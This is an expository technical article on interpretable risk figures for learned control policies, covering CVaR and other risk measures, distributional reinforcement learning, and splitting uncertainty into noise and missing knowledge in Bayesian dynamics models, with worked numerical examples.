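# Interpretable risk assessment in learned control policies through explicit uncertainty modelling

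## Risk, uncertainty and what a risk estimate has to say

A learned control policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the controller observes. A computer learns the rule from data or from practice in a simulator, whereas engineers write the rules for older controllers. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Researchers have built such policies for controlling walking robots, cooling commercial buildings and making decisions in intensive care.

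In all of these settings the same action can turn out well or badly, and whoever is responsible for the result will want to know how badly and how often. Some designs compute this explicitly, giving each action a figure, such as a probability of failure or an average over the worst outcomes, that an operator can read and later compare with what happened. Other designs only train the policy to cope with shoves, sensor noise and altered physics, and produce no such figure. Judging what the figure adds takes some vocabulary, most of it from finance and statistics, and people use a fair amount of it loosely.

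### Policy, return and value

Suppose a warehouse robot has to carry a box to a shelf. It can drive up a ramp, which takes 10 seconds, but on one trip in twenty it slips off the edge and loses another minute while somebody puts it back. Or it can go around by the aisle, which is busy half of the time and takes 12 seconds when clear and 14 when busy. The designer gives the robot a reward of −1 for every second.

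The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. The ramp has a return of −10 with probability 0.95 and −70 with probability 0.05. The aisle has a return of −12 or −14. The policy is the rule the robot uses to choose between the ramp and the aisle, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods that improve the policy by trial and error to raise the return.

Standard methods raise the average return, which is called the value of an action. The ramp's value is 0.95 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−70) = −13, and the aisle's is also −13. Training on value alone therefore favours neither route, although most warehouse managers would prefer one. More generally, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that two actions can have the same expected return but very different risk profiles.

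A real controller chooses many times in a row, and learning methods avoid simulating every possible future by means of Bellman's equation:

Q(x, a) = E[R(x, a)] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)]

Here Q is the value of taking action a in state x, R is the immediate reward, X′ and A′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards (the warehouse example uses 1). The value of an action is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state and action. This works because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, a property that most measures of risk lack.

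### Chance and ignorance

An estimate of one slip in twenty trips can involve two kinds of uncertainty. Even if the estimate is exactly right, nobody can tell whether the next trip will end in a slip, and more driving will not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. If the estimate is based on only twenty trips, the true rate could easily be 1% or 15%, and another thousand trips would narrow it down. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge.

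Chance and ignorance call for different remedies. The warehouse can fit a guard rail or use the aisle to protect against chance. If the problem is ignorance, it can collect more data or hand the decision to a person for now. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, link the need for this distinction to practical uses of machine learning, and to safety requirements in particular.

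The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, points out that measuring an additional feature can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. If the robot slips only when the ramp is wet, a moisture sensor makes slipping mostly predictable. More data also reduces epistemic uncertainty only if it is the right kind of data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty that is not aleatoric survives any quantity of data from the system's normal operation, yet disappears after a single observation of another kind. For example, a robot that always takes the aisle will never learn from its own logs whether the ramp has a non-slip coating, but could find out by looking at the ramp once.

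Usage also varies. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. This doesn't cover everything the designers don't know. For example, a model trained in a simulator with the wrong friction can have well-determined parameters and still make wrong predictions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two concepts. The distinction is still useful, provided that one checks in each case what the designers have counted under each word.

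### Variance, value at risk and CVaR

A risk measure turns a distribution of outcomes into one number. The oldest is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. It is 171 squared seconds for the ramp and 1 for the aisle, but squared seconds are hard to interpret in practice. Outcomes better than the mean also raise the variance as much as equally distant worse ones.

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the cutoff for the worst fraction α of returns, defined as the smallest z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. At α = 0.1, the ramp has a VaR of −10. Only 5% of ramp trips involve a slip, so the cutoff for the worst 10% falls among the good trips. The aisle has a VaR of −14, so the ramp is the better route by this measure.

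Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. For the ramp, half of the worst tenth are slips at −70 and half are ordinary trips at −10, so the CVaR at α = 0.1 is −40. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks towards 0 it approaches the worst possible return.

| Figure | Ramp | Aisle | Better route by this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
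| Mean | −13 | −13 | neither |
| Variance | 171 | 1 | aisle |
| VaR, α = 0.1 | −10 | −14 | ramp |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | −40 | −14 | aisle |

Many safety problems are simpler than this, since the robot either falls or does not. Let failure give a return of −1 with probability p, and let everything else give 0. Line up the outcomes from worst to best. Failures fill the lowest share p of the line. CVaR averages over the lowest share α. If p is smaller than α, failures take up a fraction p/α of that share and the average is −p/α. If p is equal to α or larger, failures fill the share completely and the average is −1. Therefore

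CVaR at level α = −min(1, p/α).

In the binary case, then, CVaR is a rescaled failure probability with a cap. Below the cap, it ranks actions exactly as the plain probability does, so it adds no information. At the cap, it no longer distinguishes between actions, so at α = 0.1 failure probabilities of 10% and 90% both give −1. A reader also needs to know α to interpret a value of −0.5, which means a 5% chance of failure at α = 0.1 and a 25% chance at α = 0.5. CVaR is useful where failures differ in severity, which p alone does not reflect.

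### Axioms for a sensible risk measure

The available risk measures give contradictory results, so it would help to have grounds for choosing among them. In *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, Majumdar and Pavone (2017) adapted axioms from finance for this purpose. They imagine a Robot Certification Agency that makes each owner deposit money to cover any costs the robot may incur during its operation. The deposit is the risk, and the axioms describe how a reasonable agency would set it.

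Their formulas use costs. Here, ρ(Z) is the risk figure of a return Z, and higher figures are better, so the deposit is −ρ(Z). The six axioms for returns are then as follows.

- Monotonicity: if Z is at least as high as Z′ in every outcome, ρ(Z) is at least as high as ρ(Z′). This rules out the popular mean–variance criterion, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. Majumdar and Pavone give one controller returns of −1, −2, −3 and −4 with equal probability, and another −2, −2, −3 and −4. The second is never better and sometimes worse, but mean minus variance is −3.75 for the first and −3.4375 for the second.
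- Translation invariance: a sure extra amount c changes the figure by exactly c. Variance by itself fails, because making every outcome worse by 100 leaves it where it was.
- Positive homogeneity: if all returns double, the figure doubles, so a change from euros to cents cannot reverse a decision. This excludes mean–variance again, and also entropic risk, −(1/θ) log E[exp(−θZ)], a measure from control theory in which losses weigh exponentially.
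- Subadditivity (of deposits): two robots together need no larger deposit than the two need separately. VaR fails. If each of two independent robots fails with probability 0.08, each has a VaR of 0 at α = 0.1, but the chance that at least one fails is about 15%, and the pair has a VaR of −1.
- Comonotone additivity: if two returns always rise and fall together, the deposits simply add up, since neither robot can make up for the other. The standard semi-deviation, a measure common in finance, satisfies the other five axioms and fails this one.
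- Law invariance: only the probabilities of the returns matter. A loss of 10 in the rain counts the same as an equally likely loss of 10 in sunshine.

The mean, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six. (Majumdar and Pavone list mean–variance as satisfying only law invariance, but it is also translation invariant, because adding a constant doesn't change the variance.) Bank regulators showed a similar preference in 2014, when the Basel Committee replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

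The deposit interpretation of the axioms requires costs in money, but the rewards of a learned controller are often not monetary. Majumdar and Pavone also doubt that the two axioms on diversification suit robots. A humanoid that has to keep its torso upright and its gaze on a target cannot do one task without the other, so the sum of two separate deposits has no clear meaning. Monotonicity and law invariance are much harder to give up than these two axioms.

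Measures that satisfy all six axioms are called distortion risk measures. A distortion risk measure can be written as a blend of CVaRs at different levels. For example, an equal mix of the mean and CVaR at 0.1 gives the ramp a value of −26.5 and the aisle −13.5. It can also be viewed as changing how often each part of the return distribution is sampled. Let τ be an outcome's position in the ranking from worst (0) to best (1). Drawing τ uniformly from the whole range and averaging the corresponding returns gives the mean, while drawing it uniformly between 0 and α gives CVaR at level α.

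*Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2018) applies the Wang measure by drawing τ evenly and replacing it with Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) + η), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A negative η pushes the draws towards bad outcomes. At η = −1, half of them land in the worst 16% of outcomes, though every outcome keeps some weight. The ramp's 5% chance of a slip then counts as about 26%, and the figure for the ramp is −25.6, against −13.7 for the aisle. In the binary case, the Wang figure keeps getting worse until failure is certain. For example, failure probabilities of 10% and 90% give −0.39 and −0.99. However, η has no everyday meaning, whereas "the average over the worst tenth" does. A positive η makes the measure risk-seeking. Dabney and colleagues still call the result a distortion risk measure,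 but it no longer satisfies subadditivity.

### Risk over the whole course and risk step by step

So far, each action has had one uncertain result, but a controller acts many times. A risk measure can be extended to a sequence of actions by applying it once to the return of the whole sequence, or by applying it at every step to the next step's risk values. The step-by-step method can give very misleading numbers.

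An accident might require two events. The first happens with probability 0.1, and if it does, the second follows with probability 0.1. Only the second causes a loss, of size 1. The probability of the loss is 0.01, so at α = 0.1 the CVaR of the whole sequence is −0.01/0.1 = −0.1.

The step-by-step calculation works backwards from the end. After the first event, the loss has probability 0.1, and the binary formula gives −min(1, 0.1/0.1) = −1. At the start, the value at the next step is therefore −1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives −1 again. This is the value of a certain loss, although the accident happens only once in a hundred runs. With six such events in a row, the true probability would be one in a million and the value would still be −1. In general, each event of probability p multiplies the step-by-step value by min(1, p/α), while the whole-course calculation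 divides by α only once.

Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, built an example in which applying CVaR step by step changes the agent's decision. The agent can accept a sure loss of 4 or take a gamble that nearly always ends well but has a very small chance of ending at −5. Step-by-step CVaR at α = 0.1 averages the worst tenth of outcomes at each step, which carries the −5 back through the tree to the start, so the agent takes the sure loss. They found the same pattern at α = 0.18 in a grid world with rewards of 3 for reaching the goal, −2 for taking an exit and −15 for falling into a pit. The step-by-step agent takes the exit immediately, while an agent that follows the whole-course plan heads for the goal.

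One reason to accept this is that whole-course risk has a defect too, as another of Gagne and Dayan's examples shows. An agent reaches state B with probability 0.1 and otherwise earns 2. At B, going right pays 0, and going left pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. Evaluated from the start at α = 0.1, the plan to go left at B has a CVaR of 0.7 and the plan to go right has a CVaR of 0, so left is better. Once the agent is at B and applies the same α = 0.1 to what remains, left has a CVaR of −2 and right still has 0. The agent therefore abandons its plan and goes right, a change it could have predicted at the start.

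Step-by-step measures avoid this. They are time-consistent, meaning that whatever ranks as less risky at the next step in every situation also ranks as less risky now. They also restore a Bellman equation, so the standard methods for finding good policies can be used. Majumdar and Pavone recommend them for sequential decisions for these reasons, but concede that the compounded figure is harder to interpret and leave open whether a measure can be both time-consistent and easy to interpret. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, say that the main appeal of whole-course measures is interpretability and that step-by-step measures are typically hard to interpret. Delage (2025) describes the same trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning Methods for Risk Averse Sequential Decision Making*.

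This problem has two partial solutions. The controller can keep its original plan by adjusting α as it goes, but it must then store the current α as part of its state. In the example with state B, α has to rise from 0.1 at the start to 1 at B. Alternatively, the designer can use entropic risk. *Distributional Deep Hedging* (2026), a paper on financial trading, cites a result that under certain conditions only the entropic family is time-consistent, and for it the whole-course and step-by-step objectives agree. But entropic risk is not positively homogeneous, so the choice of units affects how cautious the controller is.

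*Distributional Deep Hedging* points out that, outside the entropic case, the step-by-step value depends on how often decisions are made. This matters for control because two controllers for the same robot, one acting ten times a second and the other fifty, could report different risk for the same physical danger. The step-by-step value may work well for choosing actions, but the whole-course value is better for reporting risk to people.

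### Learning a distribution, and asking several networks

CVaR and related risk measures require the distribution of returns. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the mean of this distribution, while distributional reinforcement learning keeps all of it. In *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017) removed the averages from Bellman's equation, so that the random return Z(x, a) has the same distribution as R(x, a) + γZ(X′, A′). They give an example from the video game Space Invaders, in which some actions fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. For these actions, the learned distribution puts considerable probability on a return of 0, separate from the much higher returns of survival. A mean would combine the two into a return that never occurs, just as no trip over the warehouse ramp has a return of −13.

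A network cannot output an arbitrary distribution, so each method settles on a form. The three common ones differ in what they hold fixed.

C51, Bellemare and colleagues' algorithm, fixes a grid of 51 returns, evenly spaced between a minimum and a maximum (−10 and 10 in their Atari experiments), and trains a network to predict the probability of each. Updates shift these values off the grid, so the algorithm splits each probability between the two nearest grid points. A failure probability is easy to read off if failure has its own grid value. But the designer must know the range of returns in advance, and the splitting exaggerates the variance.

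*Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns. It learns N return values, each with probability 1/N, and so needs no preset range. In training, the estimate for τ = 0.1 is penalised nine times as heavily for lying above an observed return as for lying the same distance below it, so it settles where a tenth of returns fall beneath it. The method can miss rare failures because its estimates target the midpoints of N equal slices of probability. With N = 50, the lowest estimate is at τ = 0.01. A failure with a probability of 0.5% lies entirely below that level, so even a perfectly trained network would show no trace of it.

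Implicit quantile networks (IQN), from the 2018 paper that applied the Wang measure, take any τ as an input and output the corresponding quantile of the distribution. Most risk measures then require changing only which values of τ one feeds in. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it, each "reduces to choosing which quantiles to average over and how to weight them". The network also accepts very small values of τ, although training that samples τ uniformly rarely includes them.

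Both quantile methods are still in use. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) builds on IQN. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes quantiles from QR-DQN and scores them by mean–variance, which violates monotonicity, although it could have computed CVaR from the same quantiles.

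When Dabney and colleagues tested IQN on Atari games, risk-averse settings visibly changed its behaviour, but not always in the ways they expected. These settings clearly raised scores in two of six games, while CVaR at 0.1 lowered scores in two others. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may simply encourage the agent to stay alive, but they leave the explanation open.

All three methods describe chance only. Bellemare and colleagues state that their distribution concerns the randomness of the agent's interactions with its environment and not uncertainty about the environment, and both papers on quantiles draw the same line. A network that has never met a wet ramp will produce a distribution for it anyway, perhaps a narrow one, with no sign that it is guessing. (Learned distributions can also be wrong on familiar ground.)

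The usual way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, the part that comes from ignorance, is to train an ensemble of networks on the same task from different random starts and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five networks each estimate a 5% chance of a slip in one place, while in another, four estimate 0% and the fifth estimates 25%. The average is 5% in both places, but the networks disagree only in the second, so the robot should probably slow down or ask for help there.

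"The ensemble's CVaR" can refer to two different values, depending on the order of operations. In the binary case at α = 0.1, pooling the five disagreeing predictions and then taking CVaR gives −0.5, while taking CVaR for each network and then averaging gives −0.2.

Disagreement among an ensemble's members is also an imperfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, because networks that share their data and design can agree on a wrong answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, reviews the common practice of treating the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric and their disagreement as epistemic. It reports experiments in which the supposedly aleatoric part detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the epistemic part did, and concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly. Disagreement is therefore better treated as a warning than as a measurement of how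 much the ensemble doesn't know.

### Reading the policy and reading its risk estimate

"Interpretable" can describe either the policy or the risk estimate that comes with it. *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) is about the policy. In that field, an interpretable policy is, for instance, a decision tree or a short program used in place of a neural network, either copied from a trained network or optimised directly. One proposed measure of interpretability is simulatability, the time a person needs to compute the model's output by hand. Kohler and colleagues call the lack of agreed definitions the field's biggest challenge and note that trees copied from networks often grow too large for anyone to follow.

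A decision tree that a person can trace in a minute may still not show how often its actions end badly. The reverse is also common. A network with millions of parameters can output "5% chance of a slip on this ramp", which anyone can understand and test by counting slips, without knowing how the network produced it. However, a technician cannot tell from that figure whether the risk comes from the moisture or the load, unless the designers built the model to distinguish them.

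### Four questions for any risk figure

A readable number can still be easy to misread. Four questions pin down its meaning.

1. Which outcome does the number concern? It may be a fall within the next second, a failure at any time before the task ends, or a total return in which a fall is one entry next to time and energy. The ramp's CVaR of −40 mixes slips with ordinary driving time. It also matters whether the figure covers the whole course or compounds risk step by step.

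2. Which randomness does it cover? A distributional network covers chance, and an ensemble's disagreement stands in for ignorance. The name of the measure does not settle this. When Gagne and Dayan fitted CVaR to people's choices in a laboratory task, the spread in their model was uncertainty about the reward probabilities themselves, so the same formula covered ignorance as well.

3. What is its unit? A probability, seconds, money and reward points all invite different readings. A CVaR also needs its α, and a Wang figure its η.

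4. How can someone check it? Of all trips for which a controller stated a 5% chance of slipping, about one in twenty should end in a slip. A CVaR at 0.1 takes more patience, since only the worst tenth of trips bears on it directly. For an ensemble, one can test whether large errors turn up where the networks disagree. A step-by-step CVaR is the awkward case, because no tally of finished trips will reproduce it.

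## Separating noise from missing knowledge in a Bayesian dynamics model

Gas turbine operators often have plenty of logged data but little freedom to experiment, because a bad experiment can damage the machine. One way to improve the controller is to use the logs to learn a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and then train a policy in simulation on that model. But the logs cover only the conditions under which the old controller ran. Training favours states and actions for which the model predicts good performance, including some where it does so only because it is wrong. The resulting gap between predicted and actual performance is called model bias.

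*Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017) proposed a model that separates noise from missing knowledge, and a way to train policies to avoid situations where knowledge is missing. The fuller *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2018) added a separate penalty for noise. Both papers use costs instead of rewards, so lower values are better.

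### Two sources of randomness in one network

The model has the form

next state = f(state, action, z; W) + ε

Here f is a neural network with weights W, z is a random input drawn at every step, and ε is bell-shaped noise added to the output. By itself, ε would blur every prediction by the same amount. Because z passes through the network, the network can turn it into noise that varies from state to state or has two peaks. One of the test problems needs such noise: a canoeist tries to stay close to a waterfall, and from near the edge the next position is either still near the edge or, after a fall, back at the start.

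Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, whereas a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the weights, which stays broad where the data leave them undetermined. Computing this distribution exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so Depeweg and colleagues approximate it with an independent normal distribution for each weight. Each draw of the weights W is a complete candidate model of the plant. Holding W fixed and redrawing z and ε shows how much the outcome varies by chance if that candidate is right, while redrawing W shows how much the candidates differ. More data should bring the candidates closer together but does not affect future draws of z.

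### Splitting the variance and splitting the entropy

The variance of a cost c splits into two parts:

Var(c) = Var over W of E[c | W] + average over W of Var(c | W)

The first part measures how much the candidates' average predictions differ, and represents missing knowledge. The second is the noise within each candidate, averaged over candidates.

Suppose two candidates are equally likely. One predicts a cost of 1 or 3 with even odds, and the other 5 or 7. Each has a variance of 1 around its own mean, so noise contributes 1. The means, 2 and 6, are each 2 away from the overall mean of 4, so disagreement contributes 2² = 4. The total variance is 5, the same as when calculated directly from the four outcomes: (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5.

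Now suppose both candidates predict 1, 3, 5 or 7 with equal odds. The total is still 5, but all of it is noise.

Entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, gives a similar split:

H(c) − average over W of H(c | W) = I(c; W)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the cost and the weights, or how much observing the cost is expected to reveal about the weights. In the first example, the four equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 2 bits. Each candidate alone has an entropy of 1 bit, so the remaining 1 bit is due to missing knowledge.

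The two splits can give quite different results. If the second candidate predicted 105 or 107 instead of 5 or 7, the variance from disagreement would rise from 4 to 2,704, while the mutual information would still be 1 bit. Variance is therefore the better choice when the size of a cost matters, but it misses disagreement between candidates whose means are equal. If one candidate predicts a cost of 4 with certainty and the other predicts 2 or 6, the variance from disagreement is 0 even though only one of them predicts any risk, while the mutual information is again 1 bit.

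Depeweg and colleagues tested entropy as the natural choice for deciding which data to collect. In each of 150 rounds, they added 5 of 50 candidate points to the training data. On the canoe problem, choosing points by mutual information gave a test log-likelihood (higher is better) of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for total entropy. The gain was smaller on a problem with varying noise (−1.79 against −1.92) and negligible on one with two-peaked noise.

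### A training criterion with two weights

For control, the 2018 paper uses the variance split. The policy should minimise

J = Σₜ { E[cₜ] + √( β² · Var over W of E[cₜ | W] + γ² · average over W of Var(cₜ | W) ) }

where cₜ is the cost at step t, β sets the penalty for missing knowledge and γ the penalty for noise. (This γ has nothing to do with the discount factor.) With β = 1 and γ = 0, the two examples with a total variance of 5 score 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 + 0 = 4. With both weights at 1, each scores 4 + √5, or about 6.24, and the criterion no longer distinguishes them.

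To estimate J, the computer draws M sets of model weights and simulates N runs with each. This gives an M-by-N table of costs for each time step, with one row per set of weights. The average of the whole table estimates the expected cost, the variance of the row averages estimates the missing knowledge, and the average variance within rows estimates the noise. Because the model, the policy and the cost function are all differentiable, the computer can adjust the policy's weights by gradient descent on J.

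The separation is slightly imperfect because an average over N runs still contains 1/N of the noise variance. With N = 25, this adds only 0.04 to the 4 in the first example. But in a plant with a noise variance of 100 and a true disagreement of 1, the estimated disagreement would be about 5.

The 2017 criterion had only the β term, which Depeweg and colleagues derived from model bias. Computing this bias requires the true dynamics, which are not known in advance. But if one assumes that the plant's true weights are a draw from the learned distribution, the expected bias is at most the sum over time of the standard deviations of E[cₜ | W]. In the first example, the predicted average is 4 and the truth is either 2 or 6, so the gap is 2, equal to the standard deviation. The figure for missing knowledge therefore bounds the expected error in predicted cost, and one can compare it with the error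 observed when the policy runs. This interpretation depends on the assumption, which fails if no setting of the weights reproduces the plant.

The noise penalty is harder to interpret. It adds up the standard deviations of the steps, and when the noise is independent, this sum exceeds the standard deviation of the total cost. For 100 steps with a standard deviation of 1 each, the sum is 100, but the total cost has a standard deviation of 10. Like the mean–variance criterion, the penalty also violates monotonicity. At γ = 1, a certain cost of 10 scores 10, while a cost of 10 with a 1% chance of dropping to 0 scores about 10.9, even though it is never higher than the certain cost.

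### Tests on two simulated plants

The first control test used the industrial benchmark, a public simulator inspired by real industrial systems. The policy that produced the data kept two of the three controls, velocity and gain, mostly between 40 and 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the 30,000 logged transitions left much of the range unexplored. Depeweg and colleagues trained policies over 100 steps with M = 50 and N = 25, or 1,250 simulated runs per starting state. Training took about 18 hours in total on a single processor.

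They compared their criterion with three baselines. The first ignored risk (β = γ = 0). The second set β = γ, which amounts to penalising the ordinary standard deviation. The third used a network that did not model uncertainty and treated the distance to the nearest logged state as the risk.

The policy that ignored risk had a high model bias and a high cost on the true system. In one illustrated case, its predicted and actual costs diverged after about 20 steps. With β = 4 and γ = 0, the two stayed close and the actual cost was lower. Higher values of β reduced the bias more but increased the average cost. Penalising only missing knowledge gave the best trade-off between bias and cost, and any noise penalty made it worse. The distance baseline showed the same pattern with a poorer trade-off.

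The second plant, a modified version of the wind turbine simulator HAWC2 with about 5,000 logged transitions, gave the opposite result for noise. The best policies had γ = 7.5. Depeweg and colleagues explain that noisy regions are those where turbulence strongly affects the cost.

These results are a good argument for using two weights, since a single weight on total uncertainty would have been a poor choice for the industrial benchmark. But an operator who has only logs can't use the results to choose the weights before deployment, because measuring the actual cost and the model bias requires running the policy on the true system. The experiments also had no baseline trained to withstand disturbances, so it is unclear whether robust training would have reached similar costs without any risk figure.

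### What an auditor can do with two figures

Suppose an auditor learns that a proposed policy has an expected cost of 4 and a variance of 5. The total variance alone isn't enough to decide whether to run more tests. If 1 comes from noise and 4 from disagreement, a test campaign is worth paying for, because it could reduce the variance to 1 by showing whether the average cost is 2 or 6. Until then, the operator can restrict the policy to conditions that the logs cover. If all 5 comes from noise, further tests won't help, but the operator can look for a steadier way of running the plant, hold a reserve for bad days or accept the risk.

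The same simulated runs give both figures for any starting state, so the auditor can also see where the disagreement is concentrated. The location matters because, as *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* describes, more data of the same kind may not remove the disagreement. On the industrial benchmark, another year of logs at velocities of 40 to 60 would probably add little information about velocity 80.

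The auditor should also ask what the model counts as noise. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) stresses that this depends on the task and the modelling assumptions. A sensor upwind of a turbine, for example, would make part of the next gust predictable, so that part would no longer need to be treated as noise. The moisture sensor on the warehouse ramp has a similar effect.

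### Different splits that fit the same data

All of this assumes that the model separates noise from missing knowledge correctly. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Yacoby, Pan and Doshi-Velez, 2019) raises the most direct objection, and Finale Doshi-Velez was also one of the original researchers. The paper proved that the same pattern in the data can be attributed to either the weights or the random input, with an equally good fit.

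Their simplest case is a single node that adds noise z to an input x, multiplies the sum by a weight W, and replaces negative results with 0. If the true weight is 2, two observations at x = 1 with noise draws of 1 and −1 give outputs of 4 and 0. A weight of 4 with noise draws of 0 and −1 gives the same outputs, and looks more plausible because its draws are closer to 0, where the normal distribution peaks. On new data, the noise is drawn afresh from that distribution. With a weight of 4, draws of 1 and −1 then give 8 and 0, so the predictions have a mean of 4 instead of 2 and a variance of 16 instead of 4.

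More data doesn't stop the model from favouring a wrong combination of weights and noise draws. Each observation adds its own noise draw, so the wrong combination's advantage grows with the data, while the prior on the weights counts only once. Yacoby and colleagues prove, for one node and for networks with one hidden layer, that some wrong combination will almost certainly score higher than the true one as observations accumulate, whatever bounded prior the designer chooses. Their proof concerns the single most probable combination, and they leave open whether predictions averaged over all plausible weights go wrong in the same way.

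In the wrong explanations, the inferred noise depends on the input or no longer resembles its assumed distribution. The proposed solution, noise-constrained approximate inference (NCAI), penalises both problems. It also starts training with weights from an ordinary network and all noise draws set to 0, so that the weights fit as much of the data as possible before the noise accounts for the remaining variation.

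Yacoby and colleagues tested NCAI on five synthetic and six real data sets. On a synthetic set taken from Depeweg's work, NCAI reduced the mutual information between input and inferred noise from 0.43 to 0.03 and raised the test log-likelihood from −2.34 to −1.97. A Bayesian network without random input scored −2.31, so the random input had brought no benefit without NCAI. NCAI did worse than that simpler network on one real data set, about the energy efficiency of buildings, but the simpler network's 95% intervals contained only about 80% of outcomes there, against about 94% for NCAI. The tests covered only prediction, not control, and Yacoby and colleagues say that NCAI is not ready for safety-critical use.

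It is unclear how far this undermines the control results, because the two groups fitted their networks differently. Yacoby and colleagues used variational inference, a fast approximation. Depeweg and colleagues had already found that the estimate of missing knowledge vanishes under that method, and they used a different approximation. Its splits between noise and missing knowledge on two toy problems were similar to those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that serves as the standard of accuracy. This is reassuring about the approximation, but two engineers with the same data and the same network could still report very different amounts of missing knowledge because they used different fitting methods.

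Ordinary checks against outcomes would not show which of them was right. *Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) shows that a normal predictive distribution with variance s² is compatible with every division of s² into signal uncertainty and noise, even if the distribution is exactly right. The two examples with a total variance of 5 also can't be told apart by their predictions, since both give 1, 3, 5 and 7 equal probability.

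Observing several outcomes from the same situation can help separate noise from missing knowledge. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) proves that this separation is meaningful under a stronger form of calibration that tests predictions against several outcomes per situation, and that two outcomes are enough for some entropy measures. The two outcomes will be unrelated if all of the spread is noise, but will tend to be high or low together if it comes from differences that the model does not capture. A simulator can be run twice from the same state, but a plant rarely returns to exactly the same state and a patient never does.

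### A sepsis model with both figures

*Enabling risk-aware Reinforcement Learning for medical interventions through uncertainty decomposition* (Festor, Luise and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to drug dosing with a different model, which learned quantiles of the return under many plausible network weights. Missing knowledge is the variance of each quantile across weights, averaged over quantiles, and noise is the variance across the averaged quantiles. For the candidates with costs of 1 or 3 and 5 or 7, this again gives 4 for missing knowledge and 1 for noise. For the pair that predicts a certain 4 and a 2 or 6, it gives 1 for each, whereas Depeweg's variance formula gives 0 for missing knowledge and 2 for noise. "Missing knowledge" and "noise" can therefore refer to different amounts under the two methods, even for the same candidates.

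The first tests used grid worlds where the right answer was known. When nearly all experience of one square was left out of training, the estimate of missing knowledge was high at that square. When wind pushed the agent off a cliff 20% of the time, the noise estimate was highest where the wind could do the most damage.

Festor and colleagues then built a simplified model of sepsis treatment from intensive-care records, with 752 patient states and 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Missing knowledge was mostly low in frequently visited states and high only in rarely visited ones. They suggest that clinicians watch a patient especially closely when noise is high and missing knowledge is low, and give the recommendation little weight when missing knowledge is high. This reading is sensible, but the work is a proof of concept. Counting visits would also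 separate common from rare states, and they did not test either measure against patient outcomes.

### How well current methods separate the two

The best recent evidence comes from *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026), which tested 17 methods on 312 tasks with known true answers. The researchers built the tasks from 13 real data sets by replacing the outcomes with ones generated by known processes. Across methods, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for noise and from 0.16 to 0.69 for missing knowledge. Every method's estimate of missing knowledge followed the spread of plausible functions more closely than it followed the predictor's expected error, so the estimate can be low even when the model fits badly. The study did not test the latent-variable network or any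 control tasks.

Other researchers have pointed out that estimates of noise and missing knowledge are strongly correlated. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the rank correlation between the two was at least 0.88 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), it reached 0.91 for a Bayesian network. Correlation alone doesn't prove that the separation failed, because noisy situations may also be the poorly understood ones. In the tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, the true quantities had an average correlation of 0.42, and the correlation between the estimates exceeded that baseline by less than earlier work suggested.

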